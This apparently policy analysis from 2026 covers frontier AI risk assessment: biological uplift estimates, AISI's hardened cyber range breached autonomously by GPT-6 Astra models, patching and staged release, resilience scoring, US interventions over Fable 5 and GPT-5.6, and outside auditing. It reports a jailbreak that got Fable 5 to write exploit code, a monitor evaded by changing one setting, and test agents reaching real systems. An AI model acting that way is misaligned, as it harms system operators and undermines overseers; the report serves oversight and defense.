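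Companies have been slow to agree on a method of this kind. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, recommends that companies specify in advance how their requirements will rise with biological uplift. It also recommends a separate judgment for each way a company offers a model, since the same model may have different safeguards for different customers.

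### Stated and unstated guesses

Forecasts, trials and safety cases are evidence about different parts of the formula. Only forecasters estimate the number of attempts and the harm, which no experiment can measure, but nobody can check most of their estimates against events. A trial measures real performance, but on a substitute task and usually with a model that newer ones have surpassed by the time the results appear. Where a forecast and a trial conflict, as they did over laboratory work, the trial deserves more weight on the point it tested.

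A safety case mainly connects the other evidence. Its advantage is that it lets readers see which steps rest on an experiment and which on opinion. Clymer and colleagues' outline lists only "expert assessment" as the evidence for several important claims.

The usual objection to all these estimates is that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement. Anterola and colleagues note that nobody can test a biological risk model against past attacks, the way they can test a cybercrime model, so its inputs remain structured opinions. They decline to propose a numerical threshold for biology. Righetti cites two analysts of nuclear terrorism who used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

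*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts biological AI capabilities into risk tiers instead of giving numerical estimates, and presents the tiers as a governance heuristic, not a validated scoring system. Tiers avoid false precision, but anyone who puts a capability in the low tier must still judge how easily people could misuse it and what would happen if they did. An executive who approves a release after reading that the risk is "low" must make the same judgments. The tier doesn't record these guesses, so colleagues who disagree cannot tell which one to challenge.

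Clymer and colleagues believe that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and this seems right as long as each estimate is reported with its range. Suppose a company promised not to release a model that raised the annual risk of an epidemic above 0.8 percent. The release would break that promise under Righetti's central estimate for the dangerous scenario but not under the reviewers', and both ranges extend well above and below the limit. An assessor could not honestly say whether the company had kept its promise. The company would still learn what to investigate, since Righetti finds the evidence weakest on how many people would want to attack and whether the viruses they could make would spread.

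The numbers are more reliable for comparing two situations than for measuring the danger of either one. If the invented example assumed ten attempts a year instead of 100, every total would fall tenfold, but the filter would still remove 80 percent of the added risk. An assessor judging whether safeguards have kept pace from one model to the next may therefore not need to know the number of attempts, provided that the better model does not lead more people to try.

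## Cyberattacks: comparing models with the defenses of institutions

Institutional defenses are easiest to observe in cybersecurity, because criminals attack computer networks every day and testers can build a realistic network and see whether a model breaks in. These defenses include software makers fixing flaws, their customers installing the fixes, and security staff responding to break-ins. Biological attacks are so rare that assessors can only guess how well suppliers, laboratories and hospitals would stop one.

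### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, imitates the IT systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat it. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in earlier test networks, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route.

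*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes the technical report. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The fictional company keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate, signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and gives administrators a dedicated workstation. Software on its machines looks for malicious activity and responds automatically.

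The models had to take administrative control of the research systems. AISI gave them only that goal, and nobody helped them.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

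Models have improved very quickly at this kind of work. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, though that network did have a planted route.

When testers plant a flaw, they deliberately weaken the defense, so we learn little from a model's success about how well good security work holds up. In Zero Energy, the testers tried to build a sound defense, and the result depended on both the network and the model attacking it. The same network stopped Sol every time but never stopped either Astra model. Grading the network's security alone would have given the same grade in all three cases.

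Evaluators can also measure a trend by keeping the network fixed. The median cost of breaking in fell by a factor of about 2.5 between the two Astra models, which OpenAI released about eleven weeks apart. For defenses to keep pace by this measure, a company would have had to make its network about 2.5 times as expensive to break into during those eleven weeks.

### What the test network left out

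OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off during the tests, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them. If breaking those safeguards cost $14,000, FAR.AI's lower bound for Sol, an attacker would spend more than eighty times as much on the jailbreak as on a typical run. OpenAI's safeguards would then provide nearly all the protection, and that protection would disappear once someone published the weights of an equally able model.

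Zero Energy had no security team to notice and respond to the intrusion. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours, and the fastest took a little over five, so a team that reacted within an hour or two might have stopped many of the runs. A team that took days to react would have made no difference. When agents misbehaved in AISI's own tests in July, its general security monitoring took three days to detect unusual traffic.

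Several other conditions helped the models. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked fixes issued since September. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so although they had no passwords, they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The next version will test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

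Experts had reviewed the design, but AISI made the mistake when it set up the network. Real companies make such mistakes too, so a good security plan is limited evidence of a secure network.

In some ways a real company would be easier to attack. It has employees to deceive, old machines that nobody maintains, and usually a larger network, which offers more ways in. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

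GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so it would very likely beat this network at least three times in four. But every run attacked the same network, so the results are much weaker evidence of how the model would do against a hundred different ones. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The results were more mixed. The model did better than Sol but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and it solved none in the top category.

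### Finding flaws and installing fixes

A flaw in a program stays dangerous until somebody finds it, the maker writes a fix, and each customer installs that fix. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because they can study what changed and work out where the flaw was. Counting from the day of publication:

exposed days = days until the customer installs the fix − days until attackers can use the flaw

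Suppose attackers need ten days to exploit a software flaw and a hospital needs fourteen to fix it, which leaves the hospital exposed for four days. AI then cuts the attackers' time to one day. Even if the hospital halves its own time to seven days, it is exposed for six, two days longer than before.

Evidence from 2026 shows large gains in finding and fixing flaws. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in October. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever.

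These counts measure the software makers' work but not how long customers take to install the updates, which is the other half of the comparison. Bundling helps a little, since a company that installs one update with 300 fixes has only one update to test. But the company still has to find a time to restart its machines and make sure nothing important stops working.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list distribution, integration, organizational capacity and cost as barriers that can delay a fix or prevent its adoption. Some of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but these particular barriers are familiar to anyone who has run an IT department.

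Attackers face fewer obstacles than defenders. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reports an NCSC assessment that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks had already fallen to days and could shrink to hours. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch in hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Software companies may manage that for their own servers, but it will be much harder for a hospital that has to check whether an update interferes with its scanners.

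Officials said in both September and early November that attacks had not risen as much as the number of known flaws. Then on 24 November, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software designed for authorized security testing, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

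The statements are compatible, because an attacker can use AI to exploit an old weakness as easily as a new one. But "marked" is imprecise, and investigators may also have become better at recognizing AI in an attack. The safest reading is that attackers using AI have so far done most of their damage through weaknesses that organizations could already have fixed. Installing fixes is the slow step for those organizations, and finding more flaws will not speed it up.

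### The defenders' head start

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organizations that could use it to find flaws in important software. A staged release like this is meant to use the adaptation buffer, so that defenders can fix the flaws before attackers have a similar model. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI similarly gives approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

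Besides early access, defenders have the advantage of being able to examine their own source code and settings, which outsiders usually can't see. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which covers joint work with the NCSC, describes three ways defenders can use AI: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response.

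Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, is more pessimistic. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a stranger's server loses little, but a bank that lets an agent change its systems could stop its customers from paying their bills. Chismon therefore expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defenses struggle to keep up.

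Both views can be right, because they concern different steps. AI clearly helps defenders find flaws, whereas Chismon's point applies mainly to letting AI act on live systems. How much defenders benefit also depends on fixing the flaws and installing the fixes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new model can find 100 flaws in a program. During the head start, defenders find 90 of them, the maker fixes 80, and half the customers install the fixes. When attackers get a similar model, they can use 20 flaws against the customers who updated and all 100 against those who did not.

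The length of the head start also matters. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, which would put open models at Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. But AISI based the estimate on progress up to February and cautioned that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that came afterward. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that open models are much cheaper to run, so attackers who can wait will also pay less.

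It is also uncertain whether one thorough cleanup would protect software against several generations of models. Irregular's tests suggest it would not, since GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. If different models keep finding different flaws, developers would need a new head start for each major model, long enough for experts to write the fixes and for customers to install them.

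The best long-term argument for defenders is that makers of new software can run the strongest available model on a program before selling it, so many flaws would never reach customers. This does little for old equipment that nobody updates. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected that by 2027 some systems would keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion would not. The attacks it described in November fit that forecast.

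On this evidence, staged release is worthwhile but addresses only part of the problem. It gives an advantage to organizations that can act on what a model finds. A developer that cites the defenders' advantage as a reason for release should be able to say which defenders it means and how much progress they have made.

### Scoring a country's resilience

To answer that for a whole country, an assessor needs to measure more than software. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how well a society could withstand harm from advanced AI. It borrows the approach from research on natural disasters and other shocks, and sorts the indicators into three categories.

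| Category | Meaning | Examples for cyberattacks | Examples for chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Reliance on digital services, severity of past attacks | Population health and density, presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering right after a shock | Incident response, supply of security professionals, patch adoption | Emergency services, stocks of medical countermeasures |
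| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that reduce future risk | Security training, rules for critical infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders, sharing of information about threats |

The assessor decides which conditions matter for a given threat and then picks a measurable indicator for each. The data can come from officials' answers to a questionnaire, expert opinion, published statistics or a mix of these. The result can be a total score or a label such as "high readiness".

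Some of the proxy measures are rough. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating a country's supply of security professionals from the number of people there with accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Patch adoption is a much better indicator because it directly measures whether institutions install fixes.

A total score requires weights, which the framework doesn't specify. Suppose Country A gets 80 points for incident response and 30 for patching, while Country B gets 50 for each. With equal weights, A leads by 55 to 50. If patching counts double, B leads by 50 to about 47. No formula can settle the right weights, because they depend on whether the expected attacks are ones that patches prevent or ones that a good response team has to contain.

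When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, they did not try to calculate a total. They had no agreed level of resilience to compare the country with, and many of their sources were international rankings, which can show that Australia is ahead of its neighbors but not that it is prepared. The Global Health Security Index gave them detailed data for biology, but they found no cybersecurity index that was as detailed. They still identified specific weaknesses, such as uneven adherence to good cybersecurity practice across government.

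Gandhi and colleagues want developers to use such findings when they assess risk before a release. Suppose a company found that its model could disable badly patched hospital systems. It could check patch adoption and incident response in the countries where it planned to sell the model. Where the results were poor, it could delay the release, tighten its filters or give hospitals early help.

Restricting sales country by country gives a hospital in a badly prepared country little protection, because a customer in a well-prepared country can use the model to attack it. For cyberattacks, the company would have to consider every potential target, including people in countries where it sells nothing. Country scores are therefore more useful for deciding where to send help than where to sell the model.

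### What companies add to or take from resilience

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), discussed below, consider what governments must be able to do in a crisis. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, whether or not they train the underlying models. It measures how a company's decisions change a society's resilience, and tries the method on Microsoft's public documents.

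An AI company increases vulnerability when many customers, especially operators of critical infrastructure, depend on its agents. It increases coping capacity by providing tools that help customers notice failures and staff who help them recover. It increases adaptive capacity by looking for weaknesses itself, publishing what it learns, and limiting the use of agents where a failure would be especially harmful. A tool that finds flaws and helps fix them could also shift the balance toward defenders for the long term.

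This version is easier for a developer to use because the company controls most of what it measures. Unlike a capability test, it also counts popularity as a source of risk. But an assessor would need to know how many customers turn on a company's protections, and public documents can show only which ones it offers. Simons and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that talk of resilience can shift responsibility from the companies that create a risk to the people exposed to it.

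### Planning without a forecast

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, by Mengesha and colleagues, adapts a method from defense planning and does not score countries. The researchers consider it hopeless to rank threats from advanced AI by likelihood, so they gather very different crises and identify what a government would need to be able to do in each. In their study, a "capability" is a government's ability to do something, such as contain an AI system already in use.

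The scenarios cover four classes of threat: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over AI, and extreme concentrations of power. Each class has eight scenarios that differ along three set dimensions, such as whether someone intended the harm. This guards against a perceived fault in an older American exercise, in which 12 of the 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism.

Raters consider each government capability in each scenario and answer three yes-or-no questions: whether it would apply, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether it has no substitute. They then rate its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. A government that wants to avoid regrets can pick the capabilities that help in the most scenarios with tolerable side effects, while one that is most concerned about worst cases can pick those it could not replace in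 the most severe scenarios.

In the pilot, existing institutions seemed better able to respond to cyber and biological crises than to a loss of control. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful in almost every scenario and ranked near the top under most decision rules, but they were rarely enough to stop a crisis outright. Mobilizing institutions would do so in only 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed AI system.

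Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative, with good reason. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, did the rating itself and gave each pairing at most two ratings. The method is more convincing than the numbers. Establishing whether any official has the legal power to shut down a rented data center is far easier than estimating the probability that someone will need to.

### Whether preparedness scores predict anything

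A resilience score is useful for a release decision only if countries or companies with better scores do better in a real incident. The evidence on this is thin, and some of it is discouraging. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Britain prepared seriously for one, but its plans did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, so they were of little use against COVID-19. One failure does not show that preparation is useless, since Britain might have done even worse without it.

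The Zero Energy network, with its encrypted traffic, separate research systems and government-reviewed design, would do well on most security checklists. It held against Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, but lost every completed run against the Astra models, the first of which came out in September. A checklist would have predicted the first result but not the second. Assessors therefore need to state which attacker a cybersecurity resilience score assumes, and recalculate the score when a stronger model appears.

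Gandhi and colleagues recognize that their framework covers a single point in time and suggest adding data over time. They also call its results a preliminary input to a broader assessment, which seems about right. Scores could become more reliable if assessors recorded them before incidents and checked how quickly each organization detected the attack, contained it and restored its services. Drills would produce some of this evidence sooner. Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, which covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, included red-teaming for the first time.

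The summer's accidents test institutions' defenses more directly than scores or drills do. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The affected organizations are not a random sample, but their defenses failed against methods that standard security advice already covers.

### What a developer can see

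An AI company can observe some institutional defenses well. If its model finds a flaw and the company reports it, the company can measure how long the software maker takes to publish a fix. Anyone can also scan the internet for servers that still run an old version of a program. Repeating both measurements every month would give the company a usable trend for major software makers and internet-facing machines.

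A developer can see very little inside other organizations' networks, so it cannot reliably tell whether a water utility in another country has security staff on duty at night or whether a hospital has tested its backups. Gandhi and colleagues struggled to get current data even for Australia, a rich country with good public statistics, and the task would be much harder in a country that publishes little. National agencies such as the NCSC receive incident reports and know local institutions, so they are better placed to judge these defenses. They also have no model to sell, whereas a developer can launch its product if it finds the world's defenses adequate.

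A developer could still make a narrower judgment without studying two hundred countries. It could identify the systems its model threatens most, measure how quickly their makers and operators fix flaws, and ask national agencies about the rest. Where it can't get information, it should assume defenses are weak. That assumption is cautious, but the attacks the NCSC reported in November exploited weaknesses that were already widely known.

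## Government and independent review of new models in 2026

National agencies can see more of a country's defenses than a developer can. In June 2026, the US government gave several agencies a role in reviewing new AI models, then intervened in the release of two companies' models before the new review process was ready.

### What the executive order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted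 partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

The benchmark measures capabilities. Another part of the order addresses institutional defenses by creating a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and by directing help to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But the order assigns nobody to judge a developer's safeguards or to compare capabilities with the defenses against them. If the NSA finds that a model is very good at hacking, the government gets early access to it, but the order gives no guidance on what to conclude about the model's filters.

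The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the section still creates the government benchmark that a mandatory system would need to determine when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The disclaimer does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

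### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Before launching Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic had its own staff, the US government, AISI and several private organizations attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic, none of them found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic told the government about the planned launch several times and heard no objection.

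Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios reports that Amazon told administration officials about the bypass on the night of Thursday, 11 June. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 the next afternoon.

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for a particular export. This one required a license for access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips to China and does not publish them, but Just Security's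 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the law is unsettled on whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted that no one had reported an expert-led evaluation behind the controls. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the action had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

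The severity of the bypass depended on what it added to the tools attackers already had, which Anthropic tested after the withdrawal. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, Amazon got past the filter but obtained nothing that other models would have refused or failed to produce. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's report could repeat the test.

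Officials may have reasoned that a bypass discovered within three days meant worse ones would follow. That would be a fair concern about a model this capable, but they have not said so. The order also left network defenders who had been using Mythos 5 without it for two weeks.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had "approved" the new safeguards, a stronger claim than Anthropic's post makes. The newspaper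 also quoted Lutnick, who wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

CAISI's reported opinion makes the reversal harder to explain, because if the old safeguards were already that strong, adding one classifier could hardly have made an unacceptable risk acceptable. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

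Two of Anthropic's promises after the dispute would fill gaps in the executive order. The company will give government partners early access to its safeguards as well as its models, so they can test both before a broad release. It is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion makes the score depend on the model's capabilities, because a jailbreak scores high only if the model can do something that other tools cannot. According to Anthropic's tests, Amazon's bypass would have scored low on this criterion.

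### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber and science offices had cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to a few approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies had been approved, and Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman had told staff in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time.

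OpenAI had assessed both capabilities and safeguards itself. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company judged Sol, the strongest version, to be below its Critical level for cybersecurity. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not assembled a complete working attack by itself. To test the safeguards, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and had outside experts look for more. It accepted the limited preview as a short-term step, but argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others.

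The preview lasted 13 days. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, a White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. A week earlier, Lutnick had written publicly about approving Fable 5. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic was under a legal order, while OpenAI had received only a request.

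But OpenAI received that request less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls act as an implicit threat behind every later request. The center is a liberal think tank that has persistently criticized Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concluded that the supposedly voluntary program was an involuntary system of preapproval.

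### What the government has not disclosed

The table shows what is publicly known about each decision.

| Decision | Who tested capabilities | Who judged safeguards | Who decided | Reasons the government published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 launch, 9 June | Anthropic | Anthropic, after tests by its staff, two governments and private groups | Anthropic | None needed |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | No government test on record | Amazon found a bypass, with no government assessment on record | Commerce Secretary | None |
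| Restoration, 30 June | Anthropic, by comparison with other models | CAISI and Anthropic | Commerce Department | A short statement, without test results |
| GPT-5.6 limited preview, 26 June | OpenAI | OpenAI, with outside testers | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | None |
| GPT-5.6 general release, 9 July | OpenAI, with any government results unpublished | OpenAI, with any government results unpublished | OpenAI, according to the White House | None |

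The government completed its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

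Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report from early August. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Various officials carry out the review, and no single office is in charge. During the 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Limiting employees' access is useful because many of the summer's accidents happened inside companies before a release.

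The framework leaves out open models, which nobody can recall after publication. It covers only models whose makers can still fix a safeguard or withdraw access.

In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the US government's AI evaluation framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House cyber office later declined to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with the nonprofit.

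The public still does not know what the benchmark contains, where the threshold lies or which models the NSA has designated. The government also has not published how it picks trusted partners, what CAISI found in its tests of Fable 5, or whether any official tested GPT-5.6 before its general release. The consequences of missing the 30-day limit are also unclear. Tech Policy Press proposes letting a developer release its model when the limit expires, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their reasons.

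Keeping the benchmark questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model on them. Secrecy is much harder to defend for the definition of a covered model or the criteria for a trusted partner. The government has also become less open about results it used to share. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a report that the administration had told the Commerce Department's AI evaluators to stop publishing their findings on leading models' capabilities.

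### What outside assessors can see

Private assessors publish more than the government does, but they usually see less of the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal arrangement, in which the developer gives an outside group access to a model over the internet, often shortly before release and sometimes in a version without refusals. The group can measure the model's capabilities and try to break its safeguards, but it cannot see which permissions the company gives its own AI agents, whether internal monitors cover those agents, or what staff do when an alert arrives.

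In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing its internal monitoring by attacking it. The employee found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made a monitor much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

In the second visit, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could ask staff how OpenAI had assembled the data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved limited. But they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there was so much material.

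*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes that outside auditors use secure access to confidential information to verify companies' claims about safety and security. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited examination to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help readers judge how thorough a review was, because companies can currently announce both a three-day test and a three-week investigation as "external review".

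Charnock and colleagues, writing for GovAI, propose that assessors work in the developer's offices with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. The developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. Assessments would run continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to the government.

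Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement of this kind, and Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Even if both keep their word, a full comparison would require someone else to judge customer-facing filters and the defenses of hospitals and utilities, because the minimum program concentrates on how companies use AI internally.

### The price of an inside view

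An assessor inside the company could learn in one week that a model has become better at hiding its actions and that the monitors have not improved. A team that saw only the model or only the monitors would learn just one of these facts. But the inside assessor depends on the company for a desk, a login and honest answers, and knows that a harsh report could end the arrangement. Evidence from pollution inspections suggests that an auditor's findings can depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

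Charnock and colleagues propose measures to limit this dependence. The assessor would keep editorial control of the report. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings simply because it disliked them, and the assessor would tell readers whether the cuts affected the conclusions. The two would agree on access and legal protections in advance.

Some of the measures they suggest to reassure companies would work against this. One is an exit clause that lets a company withdraw before the assessor publishes. A company could then read a damaging draft and leave, and the public would learn nothing. The clause would do less harm if the assessor could announce that the company had withdrawn.

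Another measure is a waiting period before an assessor can take a job elsewhere in the industry. It has to cover the developer's competitors to protect trade secrets, and the developer itself to protect the assessor's judgment, since people may go easy on a company they hope to join. An American rule of the second kind bars certain senior bank examiners for a year from paid work at a bank they supervised.

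### What state laws require

California does not require any of these arrangements. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures to reduce them, but does not require them to use any. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules but cannot use the law to stop a release.

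Illinois goes further with Senate Bill 315, which, as Charnock and colleagues note, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. These audits can catch developers that break their commitments, but a developer whose framework sets low standards for its safeguards could pass easily. The auditor is also not fully independent, because the developer hires it.

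### Who should judge, and who should be able to stop a release

The simplest system is to let companies judge their own models and publish their reasoning, roughly as California does. Companies know their models best and can change a filter within days. They also have reason to fear government review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration's secret process would probably be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the rules under President Biden. But a company cannot disclose a problem it has not noticed. Anthropic's published reports could not have included the setting that hid agents from its monitors, because Anthropic did not know about it until METR's employee found it.

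Several private assessors would catch more of these problems, and their disagreements would show readers which conclusions were uncertain. Several organizations would also be harder to silence than one. But developers could favor whichever assessor gave them the least trouble, and there are few qualified groups, so time spent inside one company leaves less for testing elsewhere. Each group would also see different evidence. The American government had the same difficulty with its estimates of Soviet strength in 1951, and it took more than two decades to settle who should combine them.

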